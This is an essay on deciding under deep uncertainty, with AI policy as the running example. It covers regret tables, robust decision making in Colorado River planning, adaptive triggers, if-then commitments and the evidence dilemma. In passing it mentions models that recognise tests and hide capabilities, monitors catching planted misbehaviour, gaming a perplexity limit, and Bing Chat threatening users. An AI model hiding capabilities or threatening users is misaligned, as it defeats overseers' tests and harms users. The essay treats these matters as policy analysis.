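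Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that maximality gives a single outlying member too much power. Suppose the committee's values of *q* run from 0.10 to 0.45. All its members prefer building capacity to waiting, so waiting is impermissible. Adding one member at 0.09 makes waiting permissible, although that member favors it by only 0.3 points and the member at 0.45 puts it 15.6 points behind. No sharp line separates plausible from implausible probabilities, so a verdict shouldn't depend on exactly where someone draws one.

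Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his measures takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected scores and divides the difference between the two midpoints by the sum of half the width of each range. For *q* from 0.05 to 0.60, this favours building capacity over waiting by

$$\frac{65.6 - 55.4}{10.4 + 22.6} \approx 0.31$$

and over strict limits by 0.64, where 1 would mean that the ranges only just touch. The measure has the advantage of giving some guidance where maximality gives none. But it still depends on the two ends of each range, and one judge considered the edges of a real person's credal set too blurred to yield even a degree of preference.

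### Keeping one number

People who defend exact credences can avoid all these rules. They form a best guess, however rough, and choose the option with the highest expected value. A person unsure where *q* lies between 0.05 and 0.60 could spread their confidence evenly over the range. Each policy's expected score changes linearly with *q*, so only the average value of *q* matters. At that average, 0.325, building capacity scores about 66 points and the other two policies about 55 each.

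Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, accepts that some long-run questions are much harder than others but denies that they require probability ranges. In cases of simple cluelessness, such as which strangers' children the timing of someone's actions will affect, further study wouldn't change the estimate, so people can ignore the question. In complex cases, the best guess is fragile, and further study has a reasonable chance of improving it. Lewis therefore treats complex cluelessness as a reason to study the questions that matter most, such as how population affects technological progress, even when they are harder to answer than how bed nets affect child mortality. This doesn't settle when further research is worth the delay.

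Greaves and MacAskill also argue, in DiGiovanni's summary, that unawareness is no more of an obstacle to using expected value than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information about what might happen but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are weighing. He also thinks that any exact probability would be arbitrary. Choosing one because it leads to better decisions is circular, he argues, since calling those decisions better already assumes some exact probabilities.

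An arbitrary number does little harm if other defensible numbers lead to the same choice, or if the options have nearly equal expected scores near the threshold where the choice changes. Someone who puts *q* at 0.09 will wait and someone who puts it at 0.11 will build capacity, but each thinks the other's policy is less than one point worse. A guess does more harm when it is on the wrong side of the threshold and the evidence supports a number far from it. If the evidence supports 0.30, a government that guesses 0.05 and waits gives up about 9 points of expected score.

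## How do planners find policies that work across many futures?

People who disagree about the probability of losing control of AI can still test their policies against many possible futures. Planners already do this for reservoirs and climate policy, using a method called robust decision making that RAND researchers began to develop in the 1990s. They simulate a policy in thousands of futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and improve it. They want a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is best in none. They don't need to agree on probabilities beforehand, but somebody has to choose the model, the range of futures and what counts as failure.

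### Regret

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there. In the illustrative payoff table for the three AI policies, the best scores are 95 under gradual change, 75 under fast change with humans in control and 70 if control is lost. Subtracting each policy's score from the best score in the same column gives its regret:

| Policy | Gradual change | Fast change, humans in control | Fast change, control lost | Maximum regret |
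|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Build capacity | 15 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Strict limits now | 45 | 30 | 0 | 45 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule for choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Here, that policy is building capacity, which is never more than 30 points behind the best policy.

Other rules that use no probabilities can give different answers. Abraham Wald's rule selects the policy with the highest minimum score. The minimums are 0 for waiting, 40 for building capacity and 45 for strict limits, so it selects strict limits. Another rule counts the futures in which a policy's regret is no higher than a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 20 points, waiting and building capacity each pass in two futures, and at 30 points, building capacity passes in all three.

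Planners at RAND often count futures in this way because, under minimax regret, a single bad future can determine which policy is chosen. They accept that no rule is best in all circumstances, and they usually ask the people making the decision to help choose one.

### How to find out when a policy fails

In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), the goal of robust decision making is better decisions, not better predictions. The method has five steps:

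1. Frame the decision. Analysts and the people affected agree on the goals, the available policies, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
2. Run each policy through the model in many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. Find the conditions under which each policy fails to meet its goals.
4. Compare what the policies achieve and what they cost, under those conditions and others.
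5. Revise the policies, add futures if necessary, and repeat.

The third step is called scenario discovery. Helgeson explains the idea behind it with a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs. The goal was at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. Hotter weather dries out the reservoirs, while more rain and snow refill them. The researchers could therefore draw a line on a graph of temperature against precipitation, separating the climates in which the existing reservoirs would meet the goal from those in which they would fall short. Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely the climate was to end up in the second group, which is easier than forecasting it in detail.

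A single dividing line is rarely enough to separate successes from failures when many factors interact. In a study of water supply in southern California, David Groves and Robert Lempert compared 24 strategies in 500 simulated futures that differed in 16 factors. They counted the strategy that looked best on the official forecast as failing in any future where its regret was high, meaning that another strategy beat it on cost by more than a set amount. A program then searched for "boxes", or ranges of a few factors that contained many failures and few successes.

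Groves and Lempert chose two boxes, defined by only three of the 16 factors. The strategy provided too little water in one, which they called Rapid Growth, and too much in the other, Soft Landing. The boxes contained 75% of the failures, but the strategy succeeded in nearly 40% of the futures inside them. More complicated boxes would have been more accurate, but a water manager can keep three factors in mind and probably couldn't keep track of all 16.

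Planners who write narrative scenarios choose their axes before they know which factors will matter to the plan. In scenario discovery, planners find those factors by examining the cases in which the plan fails.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states, as well as farms and cities in Mexico. In 2010 the states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the main dams, began studying whether the river could meet demand over the next fifty years. They used robust decision making with help from RAND.

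The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six forecasts of demand and two sets of assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate, which made 23,508 futures. The flows came from historical records, reconstructions of the more distant past and climate models. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

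Existing management tended to fail this test when the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought in which the flow averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical record already included conditions like these, so this finding did not depend on trusting a climate model.

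The analysts then designed adaptive plans from up to 40 measures, including conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Each year in the simulations, a manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set thresholds, the manager started the next measure on a list ranked by cost-effectiveness.

Evan Bloom of RAND later tried different thresholds. The river's managers missed their goals in 54% of futures if they kept to existing practice and in 11% if they carried out every measure regardless of conditions. With an aggressive set of thresholds, they missed their goals in 19% but didn't have to pay for every measure in wet futures. The adaptive plans still did too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a few years of flow don't reliably predict the next thirty.

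Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe long-term decline in flow was about 30% or more, none of the plans was likely to be enough, and the region would need something more drastic, such as water markets or new pricing. The states went ahead with measures that had shown little regret.

Planners used the method again when the rules for the two reservoirs came up for renewal in 2026. The draft plan, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), tested five options in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flows with three sets of starting reservoir levels. One test was whether Lake Powell would stay above an elevation of 3,500 feet, just above the lowest level at which its dam can generate electricity.

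| Option | Largest planned cut in deliveries to the lower states and Mexico (million acre-feet a year) | 20-year average flow at which Lake Powell is likely to fail the test (million acre-feet a year) | Futures in which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 18.6 or less | 20% |
| Basic coordination | 1.48 | 13.1 or less | 25% |
| Supply driven | 2.1 | 13.9 or less | 24% |
| Enhanced coordination | 3.0 | 9.7 or less | 82% |
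| Maximum flexibility | 4.0 | 9.0 or less | 87% |

The flow averaged 12.7 million acre-feet over the 20 years to 2025. If the next 20 years are similar, the first three options will probably fail and the last two will probably pass. The last two protect the reservoir partly by allowing much larger cuts in deliveries. Even under these two, Lake Mead spends more than half of all months below a similar critical level in futures where the flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet.

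The analysis did not bring the seven states to an agreement, and in August the government adopted a plan without one (Winslow, 2026, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*). The final environmental study had followed years of stalled negotiations (Cohen, 2026, *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*). The draft had envisaged rules lasting about 20 years, but the final plan has detailed rules for two years and a ten-year framework for developing later ones (Department of the Interior, 2026, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*). Shorter-term rules leave more room to adapt, although the change may have had more to do with the failed negotiations than with the simulations.

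RAND's planners contrast two ways to reach a decision. People can first agree on assumptions and then calculate the best policy, or they can look for a policy that they all accept for different reasons. The second helps when people disagree about the future. But the states also disagree about who should give up water, and simulating more futures cannot settle that disagreement.

### Deciding in advance when to act again

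The Colorado plans are examples of adaptive planning. Planners act now on what helps in most futures, choose signposts to monitor, and decide in advance what reading on a signpost will trigger each further action. Helgeson describes such a plan for Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam. A new runway would certainly make more noise, so the plan included paying for insulation from the start. The main airline might move its hub to Paris, so the airport would hedge by attracting other carriers. If emissions from aircraft using the airport rose by more than 10%, the airport would raise landing fees for the dirtiest planes.

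The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the Netherlands' flood protection and freshwater supply, applies the same idea to a whole country. It published its main decisions and regional strategies in 2014. According to a handbook that RAND helped to fund, it planned to review them every six years, starting in 2020, and set out to build a monitoring system suited to plans that change. Engineers who follow this approach can act without deciding today which forecast of sea level is right. For example, they might build a dike high enough for the next few decades and keep the land beside it free so they can raise it if the sea rises faster than expected.

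A government could plan for AI in the same way. It might hire inspectors and require companies to report incidents now, since both would help in most futures, and fix further steps in advance. The triggers here are illustrative:

| Signpost | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI research | A speed-up of 2.5 times | Companies need approval before training a more capable model |
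| How often monitors catch misbehaviour that testers have planted | Less than 90% of the time | Inspectors can suspend the system's use inside the company |
| Whether essential services can run without AI | A bank or power company fails a one-day shutdown drill | The company must restore its backup before adding more AI |

A trigger has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose that the danger begins at a level *C*, that the signpost doubles every *d* months, and that the government needs *m* months to measure it and *r* months to act. The trigger should then be no higher than

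$$T = \frac{C}{2^{(m+r)/d}}$$

If a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, the speed-up doubles every six months, and the government needs three months to measure it and nine to act, the trigger is 10/4, or 2.5, because the speed-up doubles twice in those twelve months. Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up at 1.7 in November 2026, and at that pace it would reach the trigger about three months later. If the speed-up doubled every three months, the trigger would have to be 10/16, or about 0.6. At a speed-up of 1, AI does not speed up research at all, so the government would have to act before the signpost showed any speed-up.

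Adaptive planning therefore suits slow changes, such as rising seas, better than fast ones. A government that fears fast change can do more now or shorten its response time, for example by passing an emergency law today and leaving only its activation for later. It could also lower the trigger, but that will cause more false alarms.

### If-then commitments

Some AI companies have adopted a version of this, known as if-then commitments, in their safety frameworks. If a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company commits to having specified safeguards in place before going further. People who expect the capability next year and people who expect it in thirty years can accept the same commitment, because most of the burden comes only if the condition is met.

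The commitment depends on a reliable signpost and on the company's willingness to act. Models that recognise tests may hide a capability, so the trigger can be met late or not at all. A company that set its own trigger can also remove it. The same problem arose in a RAND study of climate policy, in which a carbon tax was supposed to rise by rules fixed in advance. The study did not examine how one legislature could make sure that later ones kept to the rules.

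In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited the decision in a statement that called the company unsafe (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). A unilateral pause may do a lot of good if competitors also stop, but it can lead to high regret if they carry on, because the company loses its position and the danger may be nearly as great. A commitment that binds all the leading companies would do better where competitors would otherwise carry on, but it is harder to obtain.

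OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to that in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The suggested signpost is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

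In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If so, a dangerous model could stay below the limit. Companies could reduce that risk by using several signposts and acting when any one reaches its trigger, though this would cause more false alarms.

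### Few applications to AI so far

Few studies seem to have applied robust decision making to AI policy, and no well-known study has tested an AI law against thousands of simulated futures, as the Colorado planners did with reservoir rules. Researchers have mostly borrowed the general ideas. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators face deep uncertainty and should have the resources to act early, rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites work on robust decision making, including a study of British state support for nuclear power.

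One obstacle to using this method for transformative AI is the lack of a trusted model. The Bureau of Reclamation can model rivers using known physical laws and more than a century of flow records. Supporters of the method reply that a model can be useful even if it can't predict the future. RAND's early study of climate policy, for example, used a model of how businesses adopt new energy technology, with 30 uncertain inputs. Its estimates of mid-century emissions varied by up to a factor of ten. The analysts could still compare a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with technology subsidies in 1,611 futures, all consistent with the previous fifty years. They found that the combination was usually better, unless both climate damage and the obstacles to adopting new technology were small.

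Planners could use a similar model of AI to vary how fast AI research speeds up, how often monitors catch misbehaviour and how long governments take to respond. The results would be most useful if the same few factors explained a policy's failures in several quite different models.

### Who decides what is on the list?

Helgeson points out that decision theory usually starts with a finished table of policies and futures, while methods such as robust decision making help people build the table. He suggests that building it accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens. But the way people build the table can influence the answer.

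Regret depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose someone adds a worldwide ban on advanced AI, with scores of 20 under gradual change, 15 under fast change with humans in control and 95 if control would otherwise be lost. The best score in the last column rises from 70 to 95, which changes the maximum regrets:

| Policy | Before adding the ban | After adding the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 95 |
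| Build capacity | 30 | 55 |
| Strict limits now | 45 | 45 |
| Worldwide ban | – | 75 |

Minimax regret now selects strict limits instead of building capacity, although neither policy has changed and the ban is not chosen. Scenario discovery has the same problem when analysts define failure by regret. If failure means regret above 40, building capacity never fails before the ban is added, but afterwards it fails whenever control is lost. An advocate could exploit this by adding an option that nobody could carry out. Analysts can guard against it by leaving out infeasible policies and checking results against a fixed standard, such as a minimum score.

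The policy that analysts start from also affects which futures they treat as different. Suppose they start from waiting and define failure as a score below 60. Waiting passes under gradual change and under fast change with humans in control, so they might merge these two futures into one. Merging them hides the fact that building capacity scores 15 points lower than waiting in the first and 10 points higher in the second. Practitioners answer that they repeat the analysis starting from other policies. Helgeson notes that this leaves people with several descriptions of the same decision, whereas decision theorists generally expect deliberation to end with one.

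### Probabilities by the back door

The share of futures in which a policy succeeds depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose that waiting works if AI takes more than eight years to automate AI research, and that an analyst spreads the simulated futures evenly between 1 and 20 years. Waiting succeeds in 63% of them. If the analyst extends the range to 40 years, it succeeds in 82%, even though the analyst has no new evidence about AI. Each figure is the probability that waiting will work only if every date in its range is equally likely.

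The Colorado plan shows how easily people can treat the percentage of futures in which a policy succeeds as its probability of success. The Bureau of Reclamation describes its approach as non-probabilistic because scientists do not agree on how likely each pattern of flow is. Yet the draft's summary of results says that the higher the percentage of futures passed, "the more likely Lake Powell will remain above the minimum power pool".

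The percentages also reflect choices about which flows to test. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the analysts took 200 of the 400 sequences whole from three collections. They used an algorithm to pick the rest from two others, choosing those that differed most from the sequences they already had. This covers unusual conditions well but probably makes rare patterns more common in the set than in reality. The analysts also made a judgment about probability, which may well have been right, when they removed 996 very wet sequences from one collection of 5,600 before picking from it. They doubted such high flows and did not want to make the whole set wetter.

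Castle, Fleck and colleagues (2026), who have long experience of the river, asked the bureau to judge the options mainly by their performance in dry futures, since half of the years from 2000 to 2025 had been dry or critically dry. They also quoted an official's remark that every option performed unacceptably in critically dry periods, and asked for at least one that performed acceptably. A search for robust policies compares only the policies that planners have listed, so even the most robust of them may be inadequate.

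Analysts can avoid much of the confusion by reporting the conditions for failure and letting readers supply the probabilities. Changing the number of dry futures in the set would affect the 25% figure far more than the finding that basic coordination is likely to fail at an average flow of 13.1 million acre-feet or less. RAND's climate study took a similar approach, using a map with the probability of high climate damage on one axis and the probability of serious obstacles to new technology on the other. The map showed which policy was better at each point, so people with different beliefs could find their own answer.

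The analysts in that study also had a program search the factors they had not yet examined for a plausible future that would overturn their conclusion. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. Such a search is a good check on the choice of futures, but it covers only what the model can represent, so it cannot find a failure that belongs to the catch-all hypothesis.

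It is harder to establish whether the method leads to better decisions. Researchers have tested some of its tools in laboratories and with water managers, but RAND's own planners say the method needs much more evaluation. The Colorado rules for 2027 and 2028 will provide some evidence about how well the reservoirs hold up, but not about how they would have done under rules chosen another way.

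## When is it reasonable to stop considering alternatives?

Planners can always simulate more futures, but they eventually have to choose a policy because attention is limited, some options expire while they deliberate, and other people need to know what to expect. It is reasonable to stop considering alternatives when further thought is unlikely to change the choice, or when its drawbacks would outweigh the benefit of a better choice. A group can keep more possibilities open than an individual can, because each member can work on a different one.

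### Why settled beliefs help people plan

The philosopher Richard Holton compares beliefs with intentions. He imagines one family that fixes the day's arrangements at breakfast and keeps to them, and another that revises them by phone all day. The second family can adapt to anything, but its members often lose track of what they should be doing, and nobody else can make an appointment with them. Holton thinks that a settled belief, like a settled intention, gives people something to plan around. Someone who kept four incompatible possibilities open would have to remember all four and how each bears on everything else, and take them into account in every later decision.

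Holton takes the experiments by Murphy and Ross as a sign that limited minds normally start from one possibility and add others only when the need is pressing. He also denies that people have credences, which is a stronger claim than the argument about planning requires.

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, argue that believing something means being disposed to treat it as true when reasoning, unless the harm from being wrong is salient. In their example, Sarah has been told which sandwich in the fridge is almond butter and which is peanut butter. She would give the almond butter sandwich to a guest with no peanut allergy, but she gives tuna to a nephew with a severe one, though her evidence is the same. Ross and Schroeder think she still believes what she was told but stops relying on it, so she does not have to form the belief again when the nephew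 leaves.

People need such defaults even for small decisions. Someone choosing between two trains could consider that the fare has gone up, that the scanner will reject the ticket or that a thief is on board, and miss both trains while doing so. They cannot decide case by case which possibilities to ignore, because that decision would require considering just as many. Ross and Schroeder therefore suggest judging habits of ignoring possibilities by how well they balance good decisions against the effort of thinking.

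Some philosophers dispute the link between belief and reasoning. Wimmer (2021) denies that believing something always brings this disposition, and *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* discusses Alexander Dinges's argument that a high credence can simplify reasoning just as well. Either way, people have to take some uncertain things for granted.

This defence of settled beliefs does not justify the legislator in the running example in assuming gradual change. Ross and Schroeder hold that a belief is rational only if the evidence significantly favours it over its negation, and a credence of 0.40 is too low for that. Even if the legislator did believe that change would be gradual, the stakes would override the default of relying on that belief. The legislator can still settle on a plan that suits gradual change, or take for granted a narrower claim that has better evidence.

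### What should reopen a settled question?

Holton argues that it should take more evidence to reopen a question than it would have taken to change the answer while the question was open. For example, two friends who have read the reviews and agreed on a restaurant should not reconsider because of one more lukewarm review, but should if they hear of a salmonella outbreak there. Holton accepts that people who follow this policy will sometimes keep a belief they would have dropped if they had looked again.

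Someone who has stopped considering alternatives can miss a strong case against their view if the evidence arrives in pieces that are each too small to reopen the question. Suppose they have settled on a claim with a credence of 0.90 and then meet five independent pieces of evidence, each 1.5 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Any one piece would lower the credence only to 0.86, which hardly seems enough reason to reconsider, but all five together would lower it to 0.54.

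People can't guard against this by checking whether each new piece of evidence matters, because, as Holton points out, they would then already be reconsidering. They can avoid the problem by setting a fixed date for a review or by asking someone else to keep a running tally of the evidence.

A legislator who has decided to draft the five-year AI law could therefore write down what the decision covers, when it will next be reviewed, and which events would bring the review forward, like the triggers in an adaptive plan. The decision covers the law's timetable and leaves open whether change will be gradual. Until the review, the staff can draft without arguing about AI timelines every week. Narayanan's condition for reopening the question, a discontinuity in AI progress, is a trigger of this kind. But people may not recognise a discontinuity while it is happening, so a usable version would specify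 a measurement and the level at which to reopen the question.

### How long is it worth waiting for an answer?

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the person learns something before making it. The payoff table for the three AI policies has no column for the catch-all, so we have to rescale the credences in the three named hypotheses to add up to 1. They become about 0.47 for gradual change, 0.35 for fast change with humans in control and 0.18 for fast change with control lost. The best policy is then to build capacity, with an expected score of

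$$0.47 \times 80 + 0.35 \times 75 + 0.18 \times 40 \approx 71$$

If the government could first learn which future was coming, it would wait under gradual change, build capacity under fast change with humans in control, and impose strict limits if control would otherwise be lost. Its expected score would be

$$0.47 \times 95 + 0.35 \times 75 + 0.18 \times 70 \approx 84$$

Perfect information is therefore worth about 12 points, and no inquiry into these three hypotheses is worth a delay that costs more than that. Real inquiries are worth less. Suppose a study reports whether people will lose control, and is equally reliable whichever answer is true:

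| What the government learns before choosing | Expected score | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2 | 0 |
| Whether control will be lost, from a study that is right 80% of the time | 72.6 | 1.4 |
| The same, from a study that is right 90% of the time | 75.9 | 4.8 |
| The same, with certainty | 80.0 | 8.8 |
| Which of the three futures is coming, with certainty | 83.5 | 12.4 |

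The 80% study is worth so little because only one of its two possible results would change the government's choice. An alarm would raise the credence in lost control from 0.18 to 0.46, but building capacity would still be the best policy. An all-clear would make waiting the better policy, but by only 2 points. If each month of delay loses half a point, the government should wait no more than three months for this study, though it could wait two years for perfect information.

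It makes sense to wait even less time when options expire. If it will be too late to build capacity by the time the 80% study is finished, the government would have to respond to an alarm with strict limits, and the value of the study falls from 1.4 points to 0.7.

The 12-point ceiling leaves out the catch-all, and an inquiry that revealed an unlisted danger or suggested a better policy could be worth much more. The ceiling also applies only if the government delays its decision while it studies. A government can instead build capacity now and keep studying, and the inspectors it hires will produce some of the evidence. As long as the policy can still change, the study keeps most of its value without delaying action.

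### Dividing the possibilities among many people

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a choice that is reasonable for each scientist can be bad for science. In his model, a community can work on a problem by more than one method. Each person who joins a method raises its chance of success, but by less than the person before. If everyone picks the most promising method, the last few to join add almost nothing and nobody tries the alternative.

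Suppose ten teams are looking for a way to control advanced AI. There is a 0.6 chance that one approach can work, a 0.3 chance that another can, and no chance that both can. If an approach can work, each team that tries it has an independent 0.3 chance of finding out how. With *n* teams on the more promising approach, the chance that somebody succeeds is

$$0.6\,(1 - 0.7^{n}) + 0.3\,(1 - 0.7^{10-n})$$

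| Teams on the more promising approach | Teams on the other | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.75 |

The best division puts four of the ten teams on an approach that all ten consider half as likely to work as the other. Those four don't have to think it is the better approach, but a team that only wants to be on the winning side will not volunteer for it. Kitcher noticed that ambition can help. If the teams on a successful approach share the credit equally, each of ten teams on the likelier approach can expect about 0.06 of the credit, while a team that switched alone could expect 0.09. Teams that cared only about credit would move until two had switched, which raises the chance of success from 0.58 to 0.72.

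Something similar already happens in the debate over AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have worked out in detail how fast change might go, and Narayanan and Kapoor have done the same for gradual change. Readers who compare the two can learn more than they would if everyone had cautiously described something in between.

This arrangement suits research, where a failed approach mostly wastes the time of the people who tried it. But it is too risky when AI companies each act on their own guess about how dangerous their systems are, because one company's mistake could harm everyone.

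### When news travels too fast

A group that starts out divided can still settle too early. Zollman (2007) showed this by simulating a model that two economists had devised. Scientists choose between a familiar method that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know it is better. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) explains that each scientist starts with a random credence that the new method is better, and uses it if that credence is above 0.5. They then update on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If every credence falls below 0.5, everyone uses the familiar method and nobody gathers further evidence about the new one.

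Suppose the new method works 55% of the time, but the scientists are unsure whether the figure is 55% or 45%. A run of ten trials will produce three or fewer successes about 10% of the time. Hearing of a run with three successes lowers a scientist's credence in the 55% figure from 0.60 to 0.40. If the whole community hears the result, everyone whose credence was below 0.69 will give up on the new method unless other results offset it. If the scientists form a ring in which each talks only to two neighbours, only three people know the result, the scientist who ran the trials and the two neighbours, and the others carry on testing.

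Zollman found that in some contexts a community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results. These communities also took longer to reach the right answer.

He later illustrated the idea with stomach ulcers. Doctors dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause them, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) found that researchers had abandoned the hypothesis before the single large 1954 study usually credited with persuading nearly everyone that it was wrong. The case therefore supports the model less well than it seemed to.

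The simulation result also depends heavily on the model's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that poor communication is an advantage mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small experiments and little difference between the methods. Nobody can say with confidence which settings resemble a real research community.

*The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) presents an economic model in which well-connected people experiment less because they can wait for others' results. In the model's very large random networks, however, better connections never lower the average benefit.

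Groups do well when differences among their members last long enough for the group to test the alternatives, then fade. This more general finding has held up better across models, and restricting communication is only one way to produce this pattern. In *Better than Best*, groups whose members copy any solution better than their own eventually outperform groups whose members always copy the best one, because they explore for longer. Scientists who start with extreme opinions also keep alternatives under consideration. But Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's warning that combining extreme opinions with restricted information is worse than either alone, because the differences then last too long.

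That warning may apply to AI. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 debate on AI risk were still far apart after eight weeks. They are unlikely to agree too soon, so sharing results more widely would probably help them more than harm them.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments may find it especially hard to decide when to stop considering alternatives, because AI may change faster than anyone can study it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage. More than 100 experts helped to produce the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

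Evidence about AI can also go out of date within months. Drawing on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Within months, METR put the figure for one model at 3.1 hours. The two figures may reflect slightly different standards of reliability, but that would not explain a sixfold gap.

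The best-known call for more evidence came in September 2024, days before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a disputed bill on the safety of advanced AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". It warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. It also called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines.

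Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noticed that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy at the time were critics of the bill who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. They implied that policy should not address such risks until more is known.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high bar for evidence favours inaction, because the evidence that reaches policymakers is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Harms that are easy to measure also get more study than subtle ones, and the companies that regulation would affect pay for much of the research.

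A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Those successes were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, because nine in a row are only about 1.4 times as likely with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per flight as with a 1 in 25 chance.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI (substantive regulation) from rules about how they do it (process regulation). Poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is a reason to hurry with rules that produce information. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registering advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, Canada and Britain had met only one of the aims, by setting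 up a government institute to study AI.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also asked for more transparency, early warning of dangerous capabilities and reports of harm after release, and thought a registry of capable models might help. They proposed a blueprint matching possible developments to policy responses, much like a set of if-then commitments. Casper and colleagues object that the article's milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been reached, so a government could wait for them indefinitely.

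The payoff table suggests that a single standard of evidence would be a mistake. Building capacity becomes the best policy at a much lower probability of losing control than strict limits do, so a government that demanded as much evidence for building capacity as for strict limits would put it off for too long. A government can require strong evidence before adopting highly committal policies and much less before adopting cheap, reversible ones.

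Process rules help only if the information arrives in time and somebody acts on it. If a dangerous system could appear with little warning, a government may have to impose some substantive limits before it has strong evidence for them.

### Uncertainty as a delaying tactic

Casper and colleagues connect the dispute to earlier ones over tobacco and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Scientists always have more questions, so an industry that wants to delay regulation can usually find a real uncertainty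 to point to.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adapts Zollman's model to study how propaganda reaches policymakers. An industry can mislead them without falsifying anything. Suppose that a product is harmful, that each of ten studies has a 60% chance of reaching the right conclusion, and that six find harm while four do not. A policymaker who initially assigns a probability of 0.50 to the product being harmful should raise it to 0.69 after seeing all ten studies. One who sees only the four reassuring studies, and doesn't know about the others, will lower it to 0.16.

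Similar motives could influence the debate over AI. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not list. A note added later says that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the views were their own. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not refute it, and many people who ask for better evidence about AI sincerely want it.

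When someone argues that the evidence is too uncertain to act on, a policymaker can test the argument by asking what evidence would be enough and whether that person supports collecting it. A company that considers the evidence too weak to justify limits on its models should find it hard to object to reporting its own test results.
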